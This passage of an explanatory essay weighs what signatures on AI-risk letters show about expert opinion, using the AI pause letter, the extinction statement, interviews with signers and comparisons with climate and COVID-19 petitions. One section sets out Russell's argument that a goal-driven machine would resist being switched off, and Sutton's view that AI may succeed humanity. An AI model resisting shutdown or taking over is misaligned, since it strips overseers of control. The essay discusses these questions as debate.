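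But LeCun has since left Meta to start his own company, and he holds his opinions just as strongly. Self-interest doesn't explain the other two laureates' positions any better. Hinton gave up a job before he signed, and Bengio is a university professor.

### What LeCun and the signers disagree about

Part of the disagreement is about today's systems. In The Decoder's account of the 2025 dispute, LeCun argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are overrated and heading for a dead end. If he is right, the systems that the pause letter's signers wanted to stop would never have become the kind of machine they fear, and a pause would have delayed useful products for little benefit. Bengio's "few years" would also be far too short. The French technology magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that LeCun still thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence.

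This is harder to argue now that Anthropic's staff report handing more and more of their research work to such models. LeCun could still be right, because a system could be very useful to researchers and yet hit a limit well short of human intelligence. But a tool that speeds up research might help to find whatever method comes next, which weakens the case for ignoring such systems in the meantime.

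They also disagree about whether an extremely capable machine would be hard to control. LeCun argues that such a machine would have no natural desire to preserve itself, because people got that desire from evolution and engineers need not build it in. Russell's answer is in *Human Compatible*, which the Future of Life Institute cites in the notes to the pause letter. He argues that almost any goal gives a capable enough machine a reason to stay switched on, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off on the way, because it could not fetch the coffee if it were off.

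LeCun can reply that engineers would add further goals, such as obeying people and not harming them. That weakens Russell's example somewhat, because the robot would also have the goal of letting people switch it off. The remaining engineering question is whether anyone can specify those further goals reliably before building a machine that is too capable to correct. In a quotation that Hardin published with the superintelligence statement, Bengio said that scientists must determine how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". He evidently thinks that they don't know yet. LeCun expects them to work it out along the way, as engineers have with other machines. Neither man can point to a test that settles this, because nobody has built such a machine.

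LeCun has also attacked the motives of people who warn about AI. He called Dario Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about advanced AI while building it. That charge doesn't apply to Hinton, Bengio or Russell, because none of them was running a company that trains frontier models.

Scientists can also sign without believing everything the industry says about itself. Russell signed all three statements, but he has warned that inflated expectations of AI could end in a sudden loss of confidence like the dot-com crash. He agrees with LeCun that some people are promising too much, but he doesn't conclude that the long-term danger is small. He described the superintelligence statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

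### Barto and Sutton

Barto and Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning, also divided, and only one of them is on the list of signatories. Barto had supervised Sutton's doctorate, and the two developed much of the theory together over several decades.

Barto is number 94 in Career Settler's unofficial copy of the pause letter, which dates from the letter's first days. Someone else could have entered his name, but the signature is very likely genuine, because the Center for AI Safety announced him as a signer of the extinction statement two months later.

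Sutton is on neither list. In talks since 2023 he has argued that people should expect AI to succeed humanity eventually, and should prepare for this instead of fearing it. LeCun thinks the signers are wrong about what will happen, whereas Sutton accepts that machines may well take over but objects to treating that as a catastrophe. Technical evidence could not settle Sutton's disagreement with the signers, because it is about what people should value.

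The award also shows that a prize can make a signature seem weightier without adding to what the signer knows about the risk of extinction. In May 2023 the center could present Barto only as a textbook author, but today it could count him among the Turing Award winners who signed.

### Prominent scientists outside the two groups

Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and has taught machine learning to a very large online audience, is probably the most conspicuous absentee after LeCun. He publicly opposed the six-month pause, and his name is not on the extinction statement. He thinks the danger is decades away and that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is doing now.

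Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies how machines and people form concepts, are not on the extinction statement either. Li has put more emphasis on near-term harm to society. Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in public in Toronto in June 2023, arguing that AI is not an existential threat.

The linguist Emily Bender made the complaint about distraction most sharply. In a tweet that Meyer quoted, she wrote that people should worry about the real harm companies do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

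This complaint is partly about priorities, so the critics could be right even if the risk of extinction is real. How strong it is depends on whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other. The pause letter at least mentions both, since it calls for liability for harm caused by AI and for ways to tell synthetic material from real, while the extinction statement mentions only extinction.

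Gary Marcus shows that a scientist can have one of the two kinds of worry without the other. He signed the pause letter and stood by it six months later, when the Future of Life Institute published his reasons. He complained that language models still made things up, that nobody could guarantee they would behave ethically, and that bad actors were starting to exploit them. He did not mention extinction there, and his name was missing from the extinction statement at its launch and in the October 2024 copy. Counting only signatures on the extinction statement would group him with LeCun, who had opposed a pause.

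Adding names like these to the table would bring back the problem the fixed groups were meant to solve, because distinguished signers could be added too. David Lowe, who invented one of the most widely used methods for matching images, signed both 2023 texts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed the extinction statement.

The four scientists who won Nobel Prizes in 2024 for work related to AI are another group that can't be cherry-picked in this way. John Hopfield and Hinton shared the physics prize for work on neural networks. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared in the chemistry prize for a system that predicts the structure of proteins. Hopfield is number 14 on the early copy of the pause letter but isn't on the extinction statement. Hinton and Hassabis signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, and Jumper signed neither. Half of the four therefore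 signed the extinction statement, as did half of the 12 in the table, and three of the four signed at least one of the two warnings.

### What do two very highly cited signers show?

In its launch announcement, the Center for AI Safety described Hinton and Bengio as the "top two most cited computer scientists". The University of Oxford called Hinton the world's most-cited computer scientist in 2024. Hardin, writing for the Future of Life Institute, called Bengio the most cited AI scientist. The center's newsletter went much further in *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*, which mentions "the two most cited scientists of all time" without naming them, presumably referring to Hinton and Bengio.

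The center didn't name the ranking behind its 2023 claim, and rankings can differ because databases count different publications and totals change daily. Hinton and Bengio may have swapped places between 2024 and 2025, or the organisations may have used different rankings. It would not be surprising if both ranked at or near the top among computer scientists. But comparing citations "of all time" puts anyone who worked before the war at a huge disadvantage, because scientists now publish far more papers than they did a century ago and list more references in each.

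The more modest claim is useful because it refutes the idea that only outsiders, or people who don't understand the technology, worry about extinction. Other researchers cite Hinton and Bengio because they build on the two men's work, and few people, if any, have a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

Citing someone's work doesn't mean agreeing with them about anything else, though. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun wrote a famous review of deep learning together in 2015. Every citation of that review adds one to each man's total, including that of LeCun, who thinks the other two are wrong about extinction. Similarly, the first work cited in the pause letter's notes is a paper that Bender co-wrote, and she is one of the best-known critics of warnings like these.

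Citations also don't measure skill at forecasting. Researchers measure that by collecting many predictions and comparing them with what happened. A common method is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives a 90% chance to each of ten events, nine of which happen, scores

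(9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09.

Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. Nobody has a score for predicting human extinction, and nobody could get one for predicting it correctly, because no one would be alive to calculate it.

The nearest substitute is a record of forecasts about AI, and famous scientists on both sides have made bad ones. Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists long after the five years had passed. In 2022 LeCun doubted that any model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could soon explain this easily. These mistakes show that inventing a technology doesn't make its future easy to predict, but one mistake each is far too little evidence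 to rank the two men as forecasters.

Forecasting extinction also requires knowledge outside computer science. The risk depends on how fast companies compete, whether governments enforce rules, and what people do with the systems. Hinton and Bengio know a great deal about whether a neural network could acquire dangerous abilities, but they have no special training in predicting how the American or Chinese government would respond.

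Two names are also a very small sample. If half of all top scientists were willing to sign and each decided independently, there would be a 25% chance that the first two on a ranking both signed, so this result would not be surprising even in an evenly divided field. But Hinton and Bengio are long-standing colleagues who have discussed the subject with each other, which makes agreement between them even more likely.

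A longer ranking would be more informative. Someone could take the 50 most cited AI researchers from a list dated before May 2023 and report how many signed the extinction statement and how many had publicly disagreed. The rest would be the hardest to interpret, because the signature list doesn't distinguish researchers who refused to sign from those who were never invited. The center could help by saying which of the 50 it had approached.

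## Did the signers believe what they signed?

Many signers believed only part of what they signed. A few early signers of the pause letter told researchers that they disagreed with much of the text, and hardly any of the signers who replied to the researchers had expected the pause it called for. The extinction statement contained far less to dispute, but one of its signers, the security expert Bruce Schneier, wrote two days after its launch that he didn't think AI posed a risk of extinction. The signers of Pacing the Frontier range from people who want a slowdown soon to people who think the current pace is not yet dangerous.

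### What early signers of the pause letter said

About a month after the pause letter came out, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked its early signers why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public. They also emailed nearly every early signer connected with MIT, because they expected emails between MIT addresses to get through. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%. They interviewed 21 people, and the others answered in writing.

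The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. One was Andrew Barto, which removes most of the remaining doubt about whether his name on the early copy of the letter was genuine.

The longer of two written forms had 20 questions, ten of which asked people to rate a statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). People rated separately whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen, which is useful because someone can want a pause without expecting one. But Struckman and Kupiec based their conclusions mainly on what people told them in their own words, and they wrote "almost none" and "a large majority" instead of giving counts.

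They found that almost none of the signers they heard from had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not believe the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, but all of them thought AI development was moving too fast. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed really expected a pause, but some did want one. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit".

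The phrase about the apocalyptic scenario comes from one anonymous respondent, and Struckman and Kupiec applied it to a large majority. In a shorter version published later, they wrote only that many respondents were not primarily concerned about existential risks, meaning risks of severe and permanent harm to humanity. This claim is much weaker, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about job losses that look almost certain. MIT News, summarising an article by Will Knight in Wired, gave a third version, in which relatively few signers were worried about a "looming threat to humanity". A signer could reject that description just because the threat seems distant. Of the three versions, Struckman and Kupiec's later, weaker one is the safest to cite.

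Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Others talked about convincing falsehoods, fraud, weapons, and the power of a few large companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called releasing systems that nobody understands "just bad engineering". Barto made the same complaint, saying that civil engineers with a new way to build a bridge don't simply build one and let the public try it.

Some of these worries were about mass death but not extinction. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, feared that people would use AI to make toxic agents that could kill many people. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was one of the few whose main worry was extinction. He argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

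The respondents also agreed with the letter more than the study's findings suggest. The Future of Life Institute asked in the letter whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, whether we should automate away all the jobs, and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. A signer who cared only about jobs agreed with part of the text, even if most headlines were about something else.

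### How far to trust the interviews

Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for an MIT course, and nobody peer-reviewed that version. They warned of its "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They also pointed out that they had heard only from people who signed the letter, not from AI researchers who rejected it.

Nobody knows what the other 106 people emailed for the study thought. Signers with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves after a month of headlines about the end of the world, or the most committed signers may have been the most willing to talk. The study also covers only early signers, many of whom the institute had approached. People who signed after seeing the letter in the news may have agreed with more of it.

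Hindsight may also have affected what signers said. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May 2023, when it was already obvious that no company was pausing. Few people like to admit they expected something that didn't happen, so some signers may have remembered being more realistic than they were. Everyone interviewed also read and approved how the paper presented them, which protected against misquotation but gave them a chance to soften what they had said.

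These problems make the proportions unreliable but hardly affect the individual cases. Two named academics said they had signed a letter they largely disagreed with, which is awkward to admit, and they had no obvious reason to invent it.

### Signing a letter for its effect

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the pause letter. He signed it because he saw it as the first time many technology leaders had said publicly that AI was too important to leave to the free market. He told Struckman that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people should deal with present dangers first.

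Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. He signed it anyway because its main signers gave it a chance of public impact. His reason is slightly circular, since his own name would help persuade others to sign. A list could grow quite long this way even if few of its signers liked the text.

Different signers hoped to influence different people. Reiner thought the letter would help companies that wanted to be cautious justify their caution. Winfield wanted to influence regulators and thought a thousand signatures would make no difference without them. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with more public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

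A signature can mean that the signer believes every claim in the text, agrees with it on balance, or supports the effect it is likely to have.

Belief in every claim is a high standard, because a thoughtful person will rarely be sure of a whole page of text. Suppose a letter makes ten independent claims and a signer is 90% sure of each. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the signer should expect at least one mistake. The claims in a real letter overlap, which raises this chance somewhat.

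Signers are more likely to have agreed with the letter on balance than with every sentence. "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this," said Rosman, who had weighed up the letter and found that its sentiment matched his own on average. Struckman and Kupiec thought this summed up their respondents' view. Such a signature is good evidence that the signer shares the general worry, but it doesn't show which parts of the letter the signer disagreed with.

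Vardi and Baeza-Yates signed because of what they thought publicity would achieve, so neither should be counted as an expert who recommended a six-month pause. Vardi was not relaxed about AI, however. He was one of three respondents who raised the idea of regulating advanced systems as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, which could restrict developers for much longer than six months.

Supporting a demand for its likely effects is ordinary politics, and it isn't usually considered dishonest. Trade unions, for example, ask for a 10% raise when they hope for 5%. Signing a factual claim one doesn't believe is more misleading, because readers who can't judge the claim rely on the signers to have done so. The pause letter contained both demands and factual claims. A signer who thought a pause was unrealistic but useful to ask for misled readers little, but one who thought the letter's reasons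 were wrong gave those reasons authority they would not otherwise have had.

### Schneier's second thoughts

Bruce Schneier believed the extinction statement as he first read it. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a post of 1 June 2023, he explained that he had focused on its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He put AI in the same category as those two and thought it deserved as much effort as future pandemics, a standard he called "a really low bar". He took the statement to mean that AI was a risk to take seriously but not to panic about.

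The press coverage surprised Schneier. He cited the New York Times headline on the report by Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, and a similar one from the BBC. In his opening sentence, Roose wrote more mildly that AI "might one day pose an existential threat". But Schneier did not blame the journalists, and accepted that he should have focused on the word "extinction".

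He was right about that. The statement asks the world to make "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, which assumes the risk exists. Schneier's reading is still understandable. Most people think of pandemics and nuclear war as disasters that would leave survivors, so listing AI alongside them can make "extinction" sound like emphasis.

In the same post, he said that people should still worry about catastrophic risks from AI and robots, because these systems act directly on the physical world and a single flaw can let an attacker into every machine of the same type. He also agreed with three critics of the statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, that runaway AI was still some way off and more urgent harms deserved more weight. He did not say he was withdrawing his name, but concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

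Schneier was one of more than 350 signers at the time, so it would be unreasonable to assume the others misread the sentence too. But he has a well-known blog where he could explain himself, and signers without one may have had similar second thoughts that never became public.

### Does a shorter text help?

Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* counted 22 words in the extinction statement. With a text that short, nobody could say they "didn't read it all", as one anonymous signer of the pause letter did. The statement also contains no policy to object to and few factual claims to doubt. In the earlier example, a signer who is 90% sure of each claim has an 81% chance of being right about both claims if there are two, but only a 35% chance of being right about all of them if there are ten.

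Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders and said that many people expressed such concerns only in private. The short text suited the center's purpose, because people can admit to a worry much more easily if they don't also have to agree on a remedy.

But a signature on such a short statement doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as the Second World War caused. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can therefore sincerely call the risk a global priority, as can someone who puts it at 50%. Geoffrey Hinton and Schneier signed the same sentence, though Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that he put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, and Schneier did not think there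 was any risk of it.

The sentence doesn't give a date for the danger either. A signer who expects it in five years and one who expects it in a hundred would want governments to do very different things this year. The center could have asked each person to add a probability and a date, but some would surely have refused, and the result would have been a public argument about numbers instead of the common knowledge the center was trying to create.

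The Center for AI Safety's descriptions of the statement have grown stronger. In the introduction that DW quoted in 2023, the center described signers as people who "take some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously", which is true of nearly anyone who would sign. In its November 2025 newsletter, it wrote that the statement was meant to "establish a consensus about risks from AI". The signatures support the first description much better than the second, because they show that several hundred people wanted more attention to the risk, but not that they agreed on its size.

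### The range of views behind Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, which thezvi reproduced in full, says only that society "may need the option to buy time". Signers had to accept only that a slowdown might become necessary and that the tools for one should exist.

The launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* includes comments from 70 of the 1,134 signers, or 6%. These comments are in one way better evidence than the 2023 interviews, because the signers wrote them before the press reacted. They can't show how common each view was, since signers chose whether to comment, but they show how much people could disagree and still sign.

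| Signer | Employer | View |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Edwards-Appell | Anthropic | It is "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them |
| David Clyde | OpenAI | Every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future is frightening |
| Francesca Surraco | Anthropic | Governments need to impose binding regulation now |
| Nate Kratzer | Meta | Good outcomes are the most likely, but the risk of catastrophe is worth preparing for |
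| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The current pace is not yet dangerous, but it could become so |
| Danny Sawyer | Google | Pacing will be extremely difficult, and a careless attempt could do more harm than good |
| Joseph Krisciunas | OpenAI | A "conflicted endorsement", because governments might misuse such powerful technology |
| Dylan Moore | OpenAI | The United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance |

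The Decoder concluded from comments like these that signing doesn't mean agreement. The signers did disagree with one another, but most of them could accept the text as written. Clyde and Hadfield disagree about how dangerous the present situation is, and the statement leaves that question open. Sawyer has doubts about pacing, which is why he wants someone to plan it properly. Nobody in the table rejects almost every line, as Vardi does.

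Joshua Achiam of OpenAI came closer to disagreeing with the text. The signers asked only about automated AI research, and he was unsure whether that was the right thing, or the only thing, for the government to learn to pace. Lauren Deason of Meta endorsed the request without being sure exactly what it meant. She wanted "much more clarity" about what it means to be able to pace AI deliberately, and she supported international cooperation to define the phrase.

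The signers also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted AI companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that a slowdown would be impossible "unless everyone does" it. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

The signers' wishes are therefore difficult to summarise. Axios reported growing momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism", which makes the request sound more immediate than it is. Fortune (2026) was closer to the text when it described tools for slowing AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, said he didn't think anyone wanted to stop AI now. He may be right about a complete stop, but Clyde was plainly hoping for a slowdown, and Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw "nothing to lose from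 collectively slowing down". Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Vie McCoy, who also signed, promised followers who favour faster progress that she would fight any permanent pause.

thezvi took the letter as unmistakable proof that many lab employees are "terrified" of what comes next. Some clearly are, including an anonymous Anthropic employee who used almost the same word, but it doesn't describe Kratzer or Hadfield. Someone who inferred terror from the signatures alone would be reading in a feeling that the drafters had carefully avoided asking anyone to express.

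Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, objected to that caution. The statement begins by saying that a much better future with AI is possible but not guaranteed. Soares called this a soft way of saying that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or over 90%. He also suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean AI models breaking into other companies' systems, while signers meant machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it. A blunter sentence might have told readers more about what Edwards-Appell believes, but it would have given Hadfield less reason to sign.

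## What can a list of signers show about the opinion of a whole field?

Even if every signature on a list is genuine and every signer meant it, the list leaves out everyone who didn't sign, which in a large field is nearly everyone. To estimate the field's opinion from the signers, a reader has to know how likely people were to sign if they agreed with the statement and how likely they were to sign if they didn't agree.

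### Two fields with the same list

Take a reference population of *N* people, such as all the authors at an AI conference, and let *c* be the share who agree with a statement. Of those who agree, a share *s*₁ sign. Of the rest, a share *s*₀ sign anyway. The number of signers is then

*N* × [*c* × *s*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *s*₀].

Now imagine two fields of 10,000 people in which nobody signs without agreeing, so that *s*₀ is zero.

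| | First field | Second field |
|---|---|---|
| Share who agree (*c*) | 10% | 50% |
| People who agree | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of those who sign (*s*₁) | 20% | 4% |
| Signers | 200 | 200 |

The 200 signers are a small minority of the first field and half of the second, but a reader who sees only their names can't tell which field they came from.

If the 200 signatures are genuine and sincere, at least 200 of the field's 10,000 people agree, which is 2%. All 10,000 could agree, because people who agree don't always sign. For the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety labelled 310 signers as AI scientists. If the world has 30,000 AI researchers, which is only a guess, those signatures show that at least 1% of them agree, but the true share could be 5% or 95%.

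Even the minimum depends on people not signing things they disagree with, and at least two academics did that with the pause letter. Rearranging the formula for *S* signers gives

*c* = (*S*/*N* − *s*₀) / (*s*₁ − *s*₀).

With 200 signers and *s*₁ at 20%, raising *s*₀ from zero to 1% lowers the estimate of *c* from 10% to 5.3%. Nearly half of the signers would then disagree with what they had signed, because even 1% of the large majority who disagree is many people.

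The best evidence on how often this happens comes from a dispute about statistics. In 2019, 854 scientists signed a comment in *Nature* that urged researchers to stop calling results "statistically significant". Hardwicke and Ioannidis surveyed the signers for *Petitions in scientific argumentation* (2019) and received 248 replies, a response rate of 29%. Of those who replied, 15% agreed with every word of the comment, 78% agreed with most of it, and three people agreed with only a minority of it. Six (2%) thought it was mostly inappropriate to abandon statistical significance at that point.

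If those replies are typical, insincere signatures lower the minimum only slightly. But the signers who didn't reply may have been less convinced, and a letter with a more controversial request might attract more signers who disagree with most of it.

### What drives the signing rate

A signing rate is the share of people who heard about the statement in time, multiplied by the share of those people who then signed. The 4% in the second field could mean that the organisers reached 5% of the people who agreed and 80% of those signed, which would suggest strong support but limited outreach. It could also mean that the organisers reached everyone who agreed and only 4% signed, which would suggest that people in the field agree but don't much care.

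Who hears about a statement depends on the organisers' contacts. In *Abandon / Retire Statistical Significance*, Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019) invited readers of a well-known statistics blog to ask for a draft of the *Nature* comment and sign it. Other invitations went out by email and on Twitter. Hardwicke and Ioannidis found that 68 of the signers were among the world's 100,000 most cited scientists, and that 53 of them worked mainly in medicine, psychology, public health or economics. No other field had more than four. Those four fields have argued most about unreliable results, so their scientists may have cared more, but they may also have been more likely to see the invitation. Hardwicke and Ioannidis warned that the signers were probably "a highly biased sample" of scientists, and perhaps not even typical of those who agreed with the comment.

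Personal ties affect the second rate, because a request from a friend or a former supervisor is harder to ignore than a link on a blog. Ioannidis (2020), in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era*, argued that junior academics may feel they have to sign when a senior colleague invites them, however casually, because their careers depend on that colleague. Such pressure raises both *s*₀ and *s*₁. Some employers forbid their staff to sign public statements, while an AI company that endorses a statement makes it easier for its staff to sign.

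Some people dislike petitions regardless of their content. Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, has signed letters about ethical issues but declines to sign any that claim to settle a scientific question. Readers therefore can't infer his view of the science from his absence from that kind of letter.

Reluctance to sign alone can have a large effect on how many people sign. Imagine ten researchers who all agree with a statement. The first will sign regardless, the second will sign once there is one name on the list, the third once there are two, and so on, so all ten sign. If the second researcher instead wants to see two names first, the list stops at one, although all ten still hold the same opinion of the statement. Organisers who recruit privately before publication are partly trying to prevent this, and their success affects the length of the list as much as opinion in the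 field does.

### What a list does establish

One name is enough to refute the claim that no serious scientist holds a view. For the extinction statement, Geoffrey Hinton's name would have been enough even if nobody else had signed. A longer list also shows that the concern isn't one person's eccentricity, and it gives journalists and officials people to question.

A list also lets other people in the field see who shares their opinion. The Center for AI Safety wanted to create this common knowledge. It may change what people are willing to say without changing what they think, so an increase in public warnings after a statement doesn't prove that concern has increased.

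Of the people who replied to Hardwicke and Ioannidis, 83% said they had expected signing to draw attention to the argument, and only 31% had expected it to make the argument more convincing. Hardwicke and Ioannidis regarded the second expectation as arguably a fallacy, because a claim doesn't become true when more people accept it.

They are right about scientists who can examine the argument for themselves. A reader who can't has good reason to care what most oncologists think about a cancer treatment, but finding that out requires the opinions of oncologists who never sign anything as well as those who do.

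### What a missing name means

In the second imaginary field, half of the researchers agree with the statement. Of the 9,800 who didn't sign, 4,800 agree. Learning that a researcher is not on the list therefore lowers the chance that she agrees from 50% to about 49%. In the first field, the chance falls from 10% to about 8%.

The calculation changes if the organisers are known to have asked her. Suppose that 60% of people who agree would sign when asked directly, and that nobody else would. Starting again from 50%, the chance that she agrees, given that she was asked and didn't sign, is

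(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29.

That is real evidence, but the chance that she agrees is still more than one in four. She may not have signed because she was on holiday or objected to one word. A public explanation is much more informative than a missing signature. Yann LeCun's absence from the extinction statement, for example, adds almost nothing to what he has said himself.

Organisers could make missing names more informative, without identifying anybody, by publishing how many people they approached and how many of those signed. If the Center for AI Safety had approached 400 AI scientists before launching its statement and 200 had signed, at least half of that group would agree with it. The center would still have chosen the 400, but a minimum of 50% for a known group is much more informative than 1% of a field whose size is a guess. None of the organisers of the four AI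 statements is known to have published such a figure.

### Climate researchers who signed public statements

Researchers in other fields have tried to learn more from signatures. The climate scientists Gavin Schmidt and Eric Steig, writing as Gavin and Eric (2010), gave two reasons for doing so in *What do climate scientists think?*. Opponents of cutting emissions had spent decades organising petitions to suggest that important scientists rejected the evidence, and researchers who surveyed opinion directly got "pitiful" response rates.

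Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert credibility in climate change*, therefore used public documents to sort 1,372 people into two groups. The "convinced" group contained 903 people who had signed one of four statements supporting the mainstream view of climate change or had contributed to the physical science volume of the 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The "unconvinced" group contained 472 people who had signed statements dissenting from that view. Three people were in both groups.

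About a third of these people were unconvinced, so counting names alone would have made the field look badly divided. But when the researchers ranked everyone by how much they had published on climate, they found that few of the many unconvinced signers were prominent in climate research. Only one of the top 50 was unconvinced, and about 97% of the leading researchers in the study were in the convinced group.

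The study also allows a rare estimate of a signing rate, because the researchers checked a fixed group against both sides' lists. *Expert Credibility in Climate Change – Responses to Comments* (2010) reported that 117 of the 619 IPCC contributors had also signed at least one of the four supportive statements. If nearly all 619 accepted the report they had helped to write, only about 19% of those who agreed had signed a supportive statement. Only one of the 619 had signed a dissenting statement. If unconvinced contributors had signed at a tenth of the rate of the others, that one signer would represent about 53 people, or 9% of the group. One signer is too few for a precise estimate, but even under this very unfavourable assumption, most of the group would still hold the mainstream view.

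Critics objected to nearly every step:

- **The groups.** IPCC reports don't recommend policies, but the supportive statements did, so an author of one may not have endorsed the other. The researchers repeated the analysis without relying on IPCC authorship and got similar results.
- **The labels.** Two critics, O'Neill and Boykoff, complained about the term "climate denier" and about putting different kinds of doubters together. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to O’Neill and Boykoff*, answered that they had not used the term for their groups, but accepted that their method could not separate positions among the unconvinced.
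- **Old or mistaken signatures.** One researcher protested that the study had classified him by a statement from 1992. Two of the three people in both groups had added themselves to a statement they didn't support.
- **Publication counts.** Slate pointed out that if journals were shutting sceptics out, sceptics would have fewer publications however much they knew. The researchers replied that nobody had produced data showing this. They also cited a sample of the unconvinced in which 30% had no documented doctorate or had one outside the natural sciences, compared with about 5% of a sample of publishing climate scientists.

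The doctorates are a good reply to Slate, because journal editors don't award them. But no adjustment to the groups could show what scientists who had signed nothing believed. The researchers admitted this, noting that "the undeclared are not necessarily undecided", and cited two surveys that had asked scientists directly. In one, with 3,146 respondents, 97% of the actively publishing climate researchers thought human activity was a significant factor in rising temperatures. The surveys are the reason to think the signatures gave roughly the right answer, so the study is weaker support for using signatures where no survey exists.

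### Rival declarations about COVID-19

In autumn 2020, scientists published two opposing documents about the pandemic. The Great Barrington Declaration recommended protecting the people at highest risk and viewed lockdowns very negatively. Supporters of the John Snow Memorandum thought that such protection might be impossible and that letting natural infection spread to build up immunity was unethical. Many people described the Great Barrington Declaration as a fringe position. *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow* (Ioannidis, 2022) tested this by comparing the original signers of each document.

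| | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Original signers | 47 | 34 |
| Original signers who were top-cited scientists | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Top-cited scientists in a random sample of 30 from a longer list | 5 | 3 |
| Original signers with a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 | 34 |
| Original signers with over 50,000 followers, April 2021 | 3 | 10 |

"Top-cited" mostly meant ranking in the top 2% of a scientific field by citations, either over a career or in a recent year. The two groups were about equally distinguished by that measure, but the Memorandum's signers had a far larger audience. Ioannidis suggested that this audience may have helped create the impression that nearly all knowledgeable scientists sided with the Memorandum.

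He also calculated a "Kardashian index" for the signers with the most followers. The index is a scientist's number of Twitter followers divided by the number expected from their citations, which is 43.3 × *C*^0.32 for a scientist with *C* citations. A scientist with 10,000 citations would be expected to have about 825 followers, so one with 50,000 followers would have an index of about 61. The inventor of the index called anyone above 5 a "Science Kardashian". Ioannidis reported values from 363 to 2,569 for these signers.

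Ioannidis's use of the index drew most of the ridicule. Orac (2022), in *John Ioannidis vs the science Kardashian and critics of the Great Barrington*, called taking seriously an index invented as satire a fatal flaw. In a longer critique, Science-Based Medicine accused him of turning the index into a weapon against the Memorandum's signers. Orac also described Ioannidis as a booster of the Declaration, though Ioannidis said he had signed neither document and had friends on both sides. The objection is fair, but the citation and follower counts don't depend on the index.

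A more basic problem is that the citation counts show what share of signers are top-cited, not what top-cited scientists think. The organisers could have raised that share by inviting more eminent people, without changing anyone's mind. The top 2% of the roughly eight million authors in the database is about 160,000 people, and only 36 of the original signers were among them. The comparison therefore includes hardly any of the most cited scientists, even allowing for the many whose field had nothing to do with the pandemic.

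Ioannidis's figures support his claim that the Declaration was not a fringe document, if "fringe" means lacking distinguished supporters. But they give almost no support to his further suggestion that its position may have been the more common one among the most cited scientists. The difference between 45% and 44% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and he acknowledged that the vast majority of the most influential scientists had signed neither document. He thought some may have feared abuse, while others probably saw that neither text was entirely right or never signed such things.

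His samples also show how much private recruitment matters. Excluding the original signers, only three of the 26 people he sampled from the Declaration's longer list were top-cited, as were only two of the 27 he sampled from the Memorandum's.

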